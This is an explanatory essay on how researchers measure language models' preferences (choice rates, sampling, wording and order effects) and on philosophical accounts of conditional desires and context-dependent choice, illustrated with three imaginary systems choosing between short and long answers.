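# Context-conditional desires and unstable preferences in AI systems

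## What does it mean for an AI system's preference to shift?

A language model is a program that writes text, and chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model constantly makes choices, such as whether to give a short answer or a long one, recommend the train or the plane, or agree to a request or decline it. When a model keeps choosing one option over another, researchers call this a preference, and they have fairly standard ways of measuring it.

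An AI system's measured preferences can change with the task or with the wording of a question. A model may favour short answers when it reviews a programmer's code and long ones when it comments on a student's essay. This could be a stable preference that depends on the task. Another model may favour short answers until somebody rephrases the question, and then favour long ones. Rephrasing gives no reason to want a different length, so this model seems to have no settled preference about length. The raw answers look much the same in both cases, with some short and some long, so telling the cases apart depends on what the researcher varied and how often the researcher asked.

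### How researchers measure a preference

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and showed them to models in pairs. The prompt contained the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", options A and B, and an instruction to reply with only the letter. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two versions of this template, one in which the model must answer immediately and one in which it can reason first.

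A single reply is weak evidence of a model's preference, because chance affects what the model writes. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics* that the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then usually draws one token from that distribution. A setting called temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw. According to Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, a temperature under one favours the likeliest tokens even more strongly, a temperature over one gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token.

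Researchers run the same prompt many times and measure the choice rate, which is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. If a model picks "short" in nine runs out of ten, its choice rate for "short" is 0.9. Mazeika and colleagues ran most prompts ten times at temperature 1. Foster ran each prompt forty times on models that fit on local hardware and ten times on commercial models, where every call costs money.

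One of Foster's experiments illustrates why each run has to start a fresh conversation. The models had to pick between two letters with equal probability while looking at a list of their own earlier picks. Five of the six switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch about half the time.

Setting the temperature to zero is not a very good substitute for sampling a model's choices many times. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that the setting removes the deliberate randomness "but not quite all of it", and *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The setting also hides how strong a preference is. Suppose two models must answer in a single token, and at temperature 1 one has a choice rate of 0.55 for "short" and the other 0.95. At temperature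 zero both will answer "short" practically every time, so a near toss-up looks the same as a strong leaning.

Repetition deals with chance. It does nothing about the form of the question, so careful researchers vary that too. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked models which of two jokes was funnier, among other things. They wrote four versions of the instruction, showed every pair in both orders, and used randomly drawn letters as labels, in case a model simply likes the letter A. With M runs of each combination, that makes 8M comparisons for every pair of jokes. (Two of their four versions also told the model that it was a professional comedian, and one can argue about whether that is only a rewording.)

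The worry about order and labels is well founded. Mazeika and colleagues found that even the best models of the time sometimes answered "A" whichever option was listed there. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format forces a choice. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a choice rate of 0.5 for each option, and it made their model of the underlying preferences better at predicting new choices. One of Foster's results fits this interpretation. Foster had models play a two-player game for imaginary dollars in which each player picks one of two actions labeled with letters. In one version, the prizes made the two actions exactly equivalent. Gemma 4, a model from Google, reasoned through that version 1,440 times and picked the first-listed action every time.

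A more basic limit of the forced choice is that the model cannot answer "it depends", which matters when its preferences are conditional. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a format in which a model can respond to a moral dilemma with one action, the other, "Equal" or "Depends". The last reply can indicate that the prompt left out something relevant, but not what it was. To find that out, the researcher has to add the missing circumstances one at a time and see whether the choice changes.

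### Preference without feeling

None of this requires the model to feel anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes several competing theories of what a desire is. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. On a pleasure-based theory, it is to be disposed to take pleasure in it seeming to be the case. Choice rates are evidence about dispositions to act, but not about pleasure.

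Most researchers who measure preferences in AI systems use the term in a limited sense. Chawla and colleagues mean only that a model's behaviour looks *as if* it came from a ranking of options. Ye and colleagues define the traits they review as systematic patterns of response, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them. A preference in this sense is a disposition to choose one option over another, which a researcher infers from repeated choices.

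An objection in the encyclopedia to the simplest action-based theory applies even to the modest notion. A woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter, but it would be odd to conclude that she wants to. Similarly, a model that always answers "A" has a tendency to do so, but the choice rate from a single prompt cannot show whether that tendency is a preference for anything in the options.

### Three imaginary systems

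Suppose a researcher asks three AI systems to choose between giving a short answer and giving a long one. The researcher offers the choice in four contexts: code review, essay feedback, travel advice and casual chat. A context is the circumstances in which a choice comes up, such as the task, the audience or the user's situation. In each context, the researcher uses four wordings. A wording is the form of the question, including its phrasing, the order of the options and their labels. Two of the wordings are plain questions, "Short or long?" and "Long or short?". The other two label the options A and B, and differ in which option is A.

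Four contexts and four wordings make sixteen prompts. Each system chooses "short" at a rate of 0.9 on four of the prompts and 0.1 on the other twelve. The systems differ only in which four prompts have the 0.9 rate.

System A:

| Context | "Short or long?" | "Long or short?" | "A: short, B: long" | "A: long, B: short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Essay feedback | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
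| Travel advice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Casual chat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

System B:

| Context | "Short or long?" | "Long or short?" | "A: short, B: long" | "A: long, B: short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Essay feedback | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Travel advice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Casual chat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

System C:

| Context | "Short or long?" | "Long or short?" | "A: short, B: long" | "A: long, B: short" |
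|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Essay feedback | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Travel advice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Casual chat | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

System A usually picks the short answer in code reviews and the long one everywhere else, however the question is phrased. System C behaves as if it prefers long answers when the question is in plain words and the letter A when the answers are lettered. System B's choices are harder to summarize. A score that only counts how often the answer changes between prompts is the same for all three systems, because their tables contain the same sixteen numbers.

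### Four kinds of variation

System A shows a context effect, a shift in choice rate that follows the context and occurs across different wordings. Moving from essay feedback to code review raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.9 in every column. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes such preferences with conditional probabilities. The comparison is between the probability that Alice picks an apple and the probability that she picks a banana, given some circumstance, such as an allergy to apples. The preference is then defined for a pair of options and a circumstance, so a change of circumstance can reverse it without making Alice inconsistent.

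Researchers have begun to vary context in this sense deliberately. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models the same pairwise question as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. They separated changes of task from changes in paraphrase, option order and temperature, which earlier robustness checks had mostly focused on.

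System C shows a wording effect, meaning that its preference shifts with the wording in the same way across contexts. Its third column is high in every row, so a researcher who used only that wording would conclude that C likes short answers, while a researcher who used any other wording would conclude the opposite. Each would get a consistent result in all four contexts and might feel quite confident in it.

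System B shows an interaction, a shift that appears only for particular pairings of context and wording. With the wording "Long or short?", B favours short answers much more in code reviews than in essay feedback. With "A: long, B: short", it favours them more in essay feedback, by the same margin. The remaining wordings show no difference between the two contexts. Averaging hides these differences, because every row and every column of B's table averages 0.3.

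The fourth kind of variation is sampling scatter, the differences between repeated runs of an identical prompt. The tables leave it out because they give each system's true rates. If a system's true rate of short answers is 0.9, ten runs will produce exactly nine short answers only about 39 percent of the time, ten about 35 percent of the time, and eight about 19 percent. So a rate of 0.8 in one cell and 1.0 in the next, after ten runs each, is no evidence of a shift. More runs reduce the scatter, but slowly. Foster puts the margin of error for a choice rate near one half at about nine percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 points with 480.

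Scatter in a model's choices may not be pure noise. Chawla and colleagues had models choose which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B picked the male athlete over the male executive and the male executive over the old woman, but then strongly favoured picking the old woman over the male athlete. They found more of these circular preferences than a single ranking with independent noise could produce, even when they held the instruction and the option order fixed. They attribute this to repeated runs drawing on several rankings, each consistent in itself. They acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could produce the same pattern, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

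A real system will show all four kinds at once, and with enough repeated measurements, researchers can work out the proportion of each.

### A pattern can repeat and still be arbitrary

A system's answers can repeat perfectly without reflecting a real preference. Suppose somebody lowers System B's temperature until all the 0.9s become 1 and all the 0.1s become 0. B now gives the same sixteen answers every time, and one could write out its behaviour as a list of conditions, beginning with "short, if the topic is travel and the question names the short answer first". But nothing about travel makes that word order a reason for brevity, and the same goes for the other three entries on the list.

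This is why "instability" needs a definition that does not depend on repetition. A preference is unstable when it varies with differences that give no reason to choose differently, whether or not the variation repeats. By that definition, B and C are both unstable at any temperature.

In one round of Foster's game, a player could earn up to $400 with one action and at most $200 with the other. Foster wrote twelve versions of the prompt, which differed only in the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they were listed, and ran each version forty times. When Gemma 4 had to answer at once, it took the first-listed action in all 480 replies. When it could reason first, it took the action with the larger prize almost regardless of letters and order, so indifference explains the immediate answers less well here than in the round with equivalent actions. Perhaps the prizes had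 too little time to affect the immediate answers. Either way, forty identical replies to one prompt did not show a preference between the actions.

Gemma 4 came closer to System B when it played the other side of the game, in a round with a still larger top prize. The stakes were again the same in all twelve versions, and the model again answered at once. When a particular action was labeled Q, the model chose it in 39 of 40 replies, wherever it appeared in the list. When the same action was labeled F and listed first, the model chose it in 1 of 40 replies.

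## What is a conditional desire?

The imaginary System A picks short answers in code reviews and long ones everywhere else, however the researcher words the question. The sentence "A wants brevity only in code reviews" can describe several different states, which can lead to different choices when somebody asks the system about code reviews while it is doing something else. Philosophers have argued about such sentences for decades, mostly with examples about food and drink.

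### One proposition or two

The standard view, as Shaw (2019) calls it in *Desire and Satisfaction*, is that a desire is a relation between a person and a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow". The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. If every proposition is either true or false, then every desire is either satisfied or frustrated.

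In a 2008 blog post, *Desires with Presuppositions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell discusses a case that is a problem for this view. Suppose that at noon you want to have an ice cream later if you still feel like it. By three o'clock you no longer feel like it, so you don't have one. If the proposition you desired was "I have an ice cream later", your noon desire was frustrated. That seems wrong, because at noon you would have said you didn't want the ice cream if you lost your taste for it.

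Shaw describes an equally awkward reverse case, in which Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. The proposition "Tom eats" is true, so his desire should count as satisfied, but it seems wrong to say that the meal satisfied a desire he no longer had.

Simply moving the condition inside the proposition does not repair the standard view. Suppose that at noon you want the statement "if I feel like ice cream later, I have one" to be true. In elementary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Losing the craving would therefore satisfy the desire just as well as the ice cream would, and you could get what you want by taking an appetite suppressant. Joining the two halves with "and" doesn't help either, because then losing the craving frustrates the desire again. Shaw notes that several philosophers have defended more careful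 versions of the if-then repair, and that others have gone to great lengths to find counterexamples.

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley proposed a more radical answer in 2008. On their account, a desire relates a person to two propositions. The object is what the person wants, and the condition must hold for the desire to be either satisfied or frustrated. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. They compare this to a conditional bet. If you bet on a horse on the condition that the race is run on dry ground, and it rains, you neither win nor lose. Ordinary desires have a condition that cannot fail.

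Suppose System A has a conditional desire whose object is brevity and whose condition is that the task is a code review. A short code review satisfies the desire, and a long one frustrates it. If the task is to give feedback on an essay, the condition is not met and the desire is cancelled, so a long comment on an essay is not evidence that System A lacks the desire.

Chappell thinks people can easily mistake other desires for conditional ones. Somebody in a class suggested the example of wanting tea on the condition that there is sugar. Chappell takes this to be an unconditional desire for tea with sugar, which the lack of sugar thwarts. The test is whether missing out is in some sense bad from the person's point of view. McDaniel and Bradley had claimed that an ordinary desire, such as the desire for Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion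 deaths. Chappell objects that you still want Bob to be happy in that case, but want to avoid the deaths more. In the comments under the post, Ben Bradley agreed that outweighing better explained this case.

The difference between cancelling a desire and outweighing it could show up in an AI system. Suppose a system that usually writes short code reviews writes a full page about a dangerous security flaw. If the flaw cancels its desire for brevity, there is no reason to expect the page to be concise. If the flaw only outweighs the desire, the page should still be about as short as a proper explanation allows.

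Chappell also asks how a conditional desire differs from a mere preference. If you were stuck with a craving for chocolate, you would rather have some than not, but that doesn't mean you now have even a conditional desire for chocolate. Ben Bradley replied that a desire is "warmer", with more pull, like an urge. Choice rates can't measure warmth, so a "conditional desire" in an AI system can mean only a stable preference that applies under a given condition.

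### Does the standard view need replacing?

Shaw thinks the puzzle about Tom depends on an ambiguity in the word "satisfied". Calling a desire satisfied may mean that what the person wanted is true, or that the person's state of mind has a true content, and these two almost always go together. But it may also mean that the desire has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends when somebody eats. A pill that erases hunger doesn't satisfy it in this sense. Conversely, a person with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, and so have what they want, while the desire continues.

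If "satisfied" means that what Tom wanted came true, his desire was satisfied, because he ate. If it means that getting what he wanted ended the desire, it wasn't, because the desire had ended before the meal. The contradiction appears only if we switch between these meanings partway through. If Tom had gone to bed without eating, his desire would have been unsatisfied in both senses, because he wouldn't have eaten and the desire would have faded without a meal to end it.

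Shaw argues that this puzzle doesn't require adopting two propositions, but allows that McDaniel and Bradley's account might still explain other things better.

I don't think the defence settles much about code reviews. It works best for appetites, and a preference for short reviews has no obvious counterpart to feeling full. It also concerns desires that are conditional on their own persistence, like the desire for ice cream if you still feel like it, whereas the condition on System A's desire is a fact about the task. So whether that desire has one content or two remains open.

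Shaw passes on a useful warning from Wittgenstein. If a punch in the stomach takes away your appetite for an apple, it doesn't follow that you wanted the punch. Similarly, if a system stops shortening its answers when it learns that the reader has plenty of time, it doesn't follow that it wanted a patient reader all along.

Another objection to the standard view is that a proposition can come true in a way that doesn't satisfy the desire for it. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue that somebody who wants milk doesn't get what they want from spoiled milk, and they use people's dispositions as evidence of what would satisfy them. A researcher can apply the same method to a model. "Looks fine" is a very short code review, but if System A never writes it and rejects it when it is offered, then A wants something more specific than a short review.

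### The best case in which the condition holds

Linguists have approached conditional desires through the meaning of sentences that combine "if" and "want". In his lecture slides *Conditional desires*, von Fintel distinguishes three readings of such sentences.

Sometimes the condition causes the desire. Someone who says they will want to work all night after three cups of coffee is predicting a desire they may not have yet. Sometimes a person already wants two events to be connected, as when we want the light to go on if the door is opened. And sometimes a preference applies only in a limited set of cases. A football fan may want Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League but want Barcelona to win if Dortmund don't. Von Fintel calls this the restricted reading.

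The definition uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Let D be the set of worlds that the person thinks might be actual, and let Best(X) be the worlds in a set X that the person ranks highest. Then:

- The person wants q if q is true in every world in Best(D).
- The person wants q given p if q is true in every world in Best(D ∩ p), where D ∩ p contains the worlds in D in which p is true.

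In the fan's case, Dortmund win in every world in Best(D). To find out what the fan wants if Dortmund don't win, we remove all the worlds in which Dortmund win and look at the best of the rest. Barcelona win in those worlds.

This differs from wanting an ordinary if-then connection to hold. To check for that, we would go to the fan's favourite worlds, in which Dortmund win, and ask who would have won if Dortmund had lost. The answer might be Bayern Munich, because Dortmund beat them in the final. The connection "if not Dortmund, then Barcelona" fails in those worlds, and yet the fan still wants Barcelona to win if Dortmund don't. (Von Fintel adds that some less ordinary theories of "if" can close this gap.)

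Restricted desires are not always about second-best outcomes. In another of von Fintel's examples, Dawn has bet on 8 and 11 at roulette. If the number is odd, she wants it to be 11, and if it is even, she wants it to be 8.

One of von Fintel's extra examples is "If he's comatose, he wants to be comatose." By this definition, the restricted reading is, oddly, true of everybody, because we consider only worlds in which he is comatose, so he is comatose even in the best of them. A restricted desire therefore doesn't show whether the person wants the condition itself to hold.

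### How strongly does a system want something, given a condition?

The restricted reading says what somebody wants given a condition, but not how much. For that we need numbers. Suppose a system thinks the following four outcomes are equally likely and values them like this:

| Task | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | +1 | −3 |
| Essay feedback | −1 | +3 |

Its favourite outcome is long essay feedback. Among the code reviews, it prefers the short one, so on the restricted reading it wants brevity given a code review.

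Richard Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, a decision theorist and no relation of the argument between McDaniel and Ben Bradley, measures the desirability of B given A as follows:

V(B|A) = V(AB) − V(A)

Here V(AB) is the value of A and B both being true, and V(A) is the probability-weighted average value of the ways A could be true. The code review row averages −1, so the value of brevity given a code review is 1 − (−1) = 2. The essay row averages +1, so the value of length given essay feedback is 3 − 1 = 2. The system cares equally about getting the length right in both tasks, although it would rather give feedback on essays.

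Bradley subtracts V(A) because when we suppose something, we treat it as background for judging other things. You can't infer how likely rain is from the probability of getting wet given that it rains. Similarly, Bradley thinks the desirability of getting wet given rain shouldn't include how good or bad the rain is. Paul Weirich also supports the broader idea of desire under a supposition. Charlow (2014), in *Conditional preferences and practical conditionals*, cites his view that the conditional utility of B on A is the degree to which someone desires B while supposing that A is true.

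Another decision theorist, James Joyce, rejects the subtraction. On Bradley's formula, V(A|A) = V(A) − V(A) = 0, so nobody can want or dread a thing while supposing that it happens. That is hard to accept, because if I suppose that my house will burn down, the fire still seems bad. Joyce instead uses an absolute measure, the desirability of A and B both holding. In the table, this gives +1 for brevity in code reviews and +3 for length in essay feedback. The absolute measure fits well with Invariance, the assumption that a proposition's desirability doesn't depend on whether it is true. According to *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Joyce accepts a thesis that implies Invariance.

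Joyce also argues that we need comparisons across suppositions in order to make choices. Suppose you can go birding or surfing, and your friend may bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks you have to compare how good the binoculars would be supposing that you go birding with how good they would be supposing that you go surfing. Bradley replies that you can work out the value of each trip separately. For birding, the sum is:

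V(birding, binoculars) × P(binoculars if birding) + V(birding, wetsuit) × P(wetsuit if birding)

You do the same for surfing and pick the larger total. Bradley grants that people can compare desirabilities across suppositions by calculating both and seeing which is greater. But Bradley objects to treating such comparisons as basic data from which to derive the numbers, because Bradley doesn't see how anyone could make them without already having at least rough numbers.

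The dispute matters to a researcher only when comparing contexts. Within code reviews, the gap between short and long is 4 points on either measure. But the measures give different results on whether the system cares as much about brevity in one task as about length in the other. Asking the system to choose between short and long within each task can't settle this, because its answers don't show how much it likes the tasks. The researcher would have to let it choose between tasks to learn that.

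### Four ways to want brevity only in code reviews

Suppose System A is commenting on a student's essay when the user adds, "Tomorrow you'll review some code for me. Should that review be short or long?" What A should choose depends on the kind of desire behind its behaviour.

Suppose an AI system, A, has a conditional desire for brevity, given that the task is a code review. While writing long comments on an essay, A is asked whether tomorrow's code review should be short or long. A still has the desire while it works on the essay, although the desire doesn't apply to the essay. A should therefore choose "short" for the review and keep writing long comments on the essay, because whether the desire applies depends on the task the question is about, not the task A is doing when asked.

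A may have **an unconditional desire that code reviews be brief**, just as you can want libraries to be quiet while you are in a football stadium. A should again choose "short". A difference appears only if A can influence whether any code review takes place, and then it depends on exactly what A wants. If A wants every code review to be brief, a world without code reviews would satisfy the desire, so an A that could only write long reviews would have a reason to avoid reviewing. If A wants there to be brief code reviews, it has a reason to look for code to review.

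It is less clear whether a conditional desire gives A any reason to seek or avoid reviews. Bradley's measure leaves out the value of the condition, which suggests that the desire gives no such reason. But one commenter under Chappell's post proposed that a conditional desire may imply preferring its satisfaction to its cancellation, in which case A would have some reason to seek out code.

**A may have one constant desire, with beliefs that differ by context.** It may want code reviews to be short only because it wants to save the reader's time, and believes that programmers skim a review for the faults, while a student given two lines of feedback will spend the evening working out what they mean. Bradley similarly explains a desire for a pear by a preference for sweet fruit and a belief that this pear is sweet. A should choose "short" for tomorrow's review, because its belief about programmers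 doesn't depend on its current task.

If the user then mentions that the programmer is a beginner who will need every point explained, A should switch to "long". If A instead had a basic desire for brevity in code reviews, it would have no such reason to switch, though another desire might outweigh the one for brevity. Explanations that appeal to A's beliefs need independent evidence of those beliefs. Otherwise a researcher could excuse any inconsistency by inventing a belief to fit. This is one reason it is hard to tell when two prompts pose the same choice.

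**A conditional desire may exist only while its context lasts.** Code reviews may bring on A's desire for brevity the way coffee brings on the urge to work all night. In that case, A has no desire about the length of code reviews while it writes the essay, so it should choose by its current preferences. If it currently prefers long answers in general, it should choose "long" for tomorrow's review but want to write a short one tomorrow. If its current preference concerns only the essay, it has no preference about the review, and its choice may depend on something arbitrary, like which option comes first.

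Even while System A comments on the essay, it is disposed to pick "short" in code reviews, so in a dispositional sense it has the preference all along. But a disposition to pick "short" once A is reviewing code is different from a disposition to pick "short" for a code review when the question comes up during another task. A temporary desire involves only the first, and the table of System A's choices shows only the first.

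### Preferring now and preferring then

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished now-for-then preferences, which someone has now about a later situation, from then-for-then preferences, which they will have about that situation when they are in it. Richard Bradley, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives an example in which the two differ. He would prefer to act bravely if confronted by a bully, but predicts that in an actual confrontation he would prefer to run. Von Fintel discusses another example, from the linguist Robert Pasternak: "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me." The speaker is expressing a present desire about being a zombie, and may well not want to be shot after becoming one.

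Questions asked during a code review measure A's then-for-then preferences, meaning what A wants during the review for that review. The user's question during the essay measures a now-for-then preference, meaning what A wants during the essay for a code review. The two should agree, as long as the relevant facts stay the same, if A has a conditional desire, an unconditional desire about code reviews, or a constant desire to save time. They can differ if A's desire is temporary.

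So if A answers "long" during the essay, and the answer holds up across wordings, that is evidence for a temporary desire. An answer of "short" is harder to interpret, because people often act now on preferences they expect to have later. You may pack a sweater on a hot afternoon because you know you will want it in the evening. Hare thought we should want to satisfy our then-for-then preferences as well as our present ones. If A follows a policy like that, it can predict that it will want a short review and choose "short" today for that reason.

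The wording of the question matters. "Which length will you choose tomorrow?" asks for a prediction, which A could get right without having any present preference. "Which length do you want the review to be?" comes closer to asking for a now-for-then preference, although a system that defers to its future preferences may give the same answer to both questions. Distinguishing these cases requires experiments that vary the task being discussed independently of the task in progress.

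Similar problems arise after the context has ended. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished desires that are conditional on their own persistence, such as a passing wish to swim when the moon rises, from those that are not, such as a desire for someone's life to go well. Shaw points out that we can't define the first kind as desires for things we want only while we want them, because that is trivially true of every desire. Shaw suggests that desires of the first kind give no reason to act once they are over, but that the others can. If Alice wanted a David Bowie song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it, even though Alice no longer wants anything.

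Suppose a developer asks A during a code review how long its reviews should be, and saves the answer, "short", as a standing instruction. If A's desire is conditional, the instruction still matches A's preference when it moves on to the essay. If it was a temporary desire of the moonlit-swim kind, it gives the developer no reason to keep the instruction after the review, though A may well want short reviews again the next time it looks at code.

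## When do two prompts pose the same choice?

System B's sixteen answers looked arbitrary because nothing about travel makes the order of two words a reason for brevity. A defender of System B could reply that "Short or long?" and "Long or short?" pose different choices, so B was not inconsistent. People defend their own choices in the same way, and although it sounds like cheating, the defence is sometimes a good one.

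### The guest and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who takes nothing when the fruit basket holds only one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, the guest chooses x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}.

A guest may take an apple when two are left but decline the last one. Economists' standard conditions for consistent choice forbid this, because removing an option the guest wasn't going to take, the second apple, shouldn't change which remaining option is best. But the guest is just being polite, since taking the last apple is rude. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

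One way to account for the guest's manners is to treat taking an apple while another remains and taking the last apple as different options. The guest ranks taking an apple while another remains above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Both choices follow from this ordinary ranking.

Unfortunately, the same trick works for any chooser whatsoever:

1. A pattern of choices is inconsistent only if the chooser faces the same options more than once and chooses differently.
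2. Any two occasions of choice differ in something, if only in the time or the words.
3. Any such difference can go into the description of the options, or into the condition under which a desire applies.
4. So no chooser ever has to face the same options twice, and no pattern of choices is inconsistent.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give a short proof that a ranking can explain any pattern of choices if options are distinguished by context. The proof replaces each option x, in each context K where it is available, with the pair (x, K), meaning "x, chosen in K". A ranking that explains the choices must put the chosen pairs in each context above the rejected ones. These requirements never conflict, because each pair appears in only one context.

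System B, run at temperature zero, chooses between two lengths in each of sixteen prompts, which gives 32 options if each length in each prompt counts as a separate option. If the length B picks in each prompt has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0, B always maximises value. Choosing by one coin flip per prompt would also always maximise value if we assigned values to its picks in the same way.

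Dietrich and List are critical of such explanations, which amount to the claim that B chose the short answer in a certain prompt because it preferred the short answer in that prompt. The explanations also give no prediction for a seventeenth prompt, because it adds two new pairs to the ranking and either could rank higher.

It is hard to dispute that choices are inconsistent only if the options are the same, or that any two occasions differ in some way. If every difference may go into the description of the options, it follows that choices are never inconsistent. People who resist this conclusion usually deny that every difference may be included, but they disagree about which differences to exclude and who gets to decide.

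### Can reason rule out a difference?

The philosopher John Broome examined this problem using the example of a traveller called Maurice, which Mamou (2018) reconstructs in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Offered two options at a time, Maurice chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. These preferences are circular, which decision theory forbids.

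Maurice explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed home instead of going to the mountains, but not if he stayed home instead of going to Rome. So there are two ways of staying home, and his ranking runs as follows, from best to worst:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of the mountains

Maurice's preferences are then no longer circular. But Broome worried that if Maurice may avoid circularity this way, so may everyone, and the rule against circular preferences would no longer exclude anything.

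Broome suggested two ways to stop it. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction, but require indifference between two outcomes unless their difference makes a preference rational. Under the first rule, "a short answer to a question that named short first" is the same outcome as "a short answer to a question that named long first". Under the second, they are different outcomes that System B ought to value equally. Either way, the word order doesn't justify B's answers.

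On this approach, which differences count depends on which preferences are rational. That requires facts about rationality that don't depend on what anybody wants, and followers of David Hume deny that there are any. Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. A moderate Humean accepts any preference that fits with the chooser's other preferences. In *Can a Humean be Moderate?* (1993), Broome argued that this position is unstable. Without rules about which differences matter, any preferences can be said to fit together, but a Humean can't accept such rules, because they exclude some preferences regardless of what else the chooser prefers.

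A researcher with Humean sympathies therefore seems to have no grounds for telling a language model that word order is a bad reason. Dreier, who was attracted to Humeanism, tried to avoid this result in *Rational preference* (1996). As Mamou reports, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he actually cares that the alternative to mountaineering is staying home. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational after all. If he does care, it should show up in another preference. He should prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, although he prefers mountaineering to "home instead of the mountains".

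On Dreier's approach, the chooser decides what counts but must support the claim with further preferences. This seems reasonable to ask of anyone who wants to excuse a reversal. But those preferences concern a choice nobody can ever face, because someone whose alternative is the mountains cannot stay home instead of going to Rome.

Mamou objects that the test also gives wrong answers. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves Rome. But she picks home over Rome, because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed behind. Rome is the option that becomes worse for her when home is the alternative, so there is no reason to expect her to prefer "home instead of Rome" to the mountains. She fails the test, although her preferences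 seem as sensible as Maurice's.

Dreier could repair the test by asking for a comparison between every pair of options-in-context, but the number of questions grows quickly. Three destinations offered in pairs give six options-in-context and fifteen ways to pair them, of which only three are choices somebody could face. The sixteen prompts about answer length give 32 options-in-context and 496 pairs, of which 480 are choices nobody could face. A language model will answer all 480 questions, but its answers may depend on the wording as much as its answers to the original sixteen did.

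Mamou suggests, more modestly, that when decision theorists assess somebody's preferences, they assume that the description of the options already includes everything the person cares about. Maurice is inconsistent if his complete list of options is home, Rome and mountains, but not if it includes two ways of staying home, and he can't claim both lists. Mamou thinks that decision theory doesn't determine which list is right, and that philosophers need a separate theory for that, which doesn't exist yet. Until it does, researchers can at least settle on one list before anyone has seen the choices.

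### Reasons that a context brings out

Dietrich and List try to say what such a list should contain. They describe options by their properties. A yoghurt, for example, may be low-fat, the cheapest on the shelf, or on sale in a shop that plays background music. In each context, the chooser cares about some of these properties, which are then called "motivationally salient". One fixed ranking of bundles of salient properties has to explain all the chooser's choices, across contexts.

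In Dietrich and List's account, a context can affect a choice in two ways. Polite Pauline, one of their characters, never takes the last fruit of its kind if she can avoid it. She cares about politeness in every context, and the context determines which fruit it would be polite to take. Weak-willed William behaves like Pauline until somebody puts a chocolate-covered pear in the basket. The smell makes him forget his manners, and he takes the biggest fruit. Here the context changes what he cares about. Dietrich and List think that framing effects usually work as in William's case and norm-following as in Pauline's, but they allow exceptions to both.

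System A could be like either of them. It may always care about saving its reader's time, which short reviews do, or working on code may make it care about brevity, while working on essays does not. Its table looks the same in both cases.

The framework avoids the redescription argument only if the researcher restricts the list of properties. A sensible list for yoghurt leaves out whether the label has an odd number of letters. Once the list is fixed, choices can contradict the framework, because it requires the chooser to pick options with the same listed properties whenever two contexts offer options with exactly the same listed properties.

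Which of the three imaginary systems pass depends on which properties are on the list. Each system is treated here as always giving its more frequent answer. If the list contains only the length of the answer and the task, System A passes. B and C fail because their answers vary across the four prompts for each task, even though those prompts offer the same listed properties. If "has the letter A" is added to the list, C passes too, since its answers fit a system that prefers the letter A above all and otherwise prefers long answers. If the order of the options and whether they have letters are also added, B passes as well, because no two of the sixteen prompts match any more.

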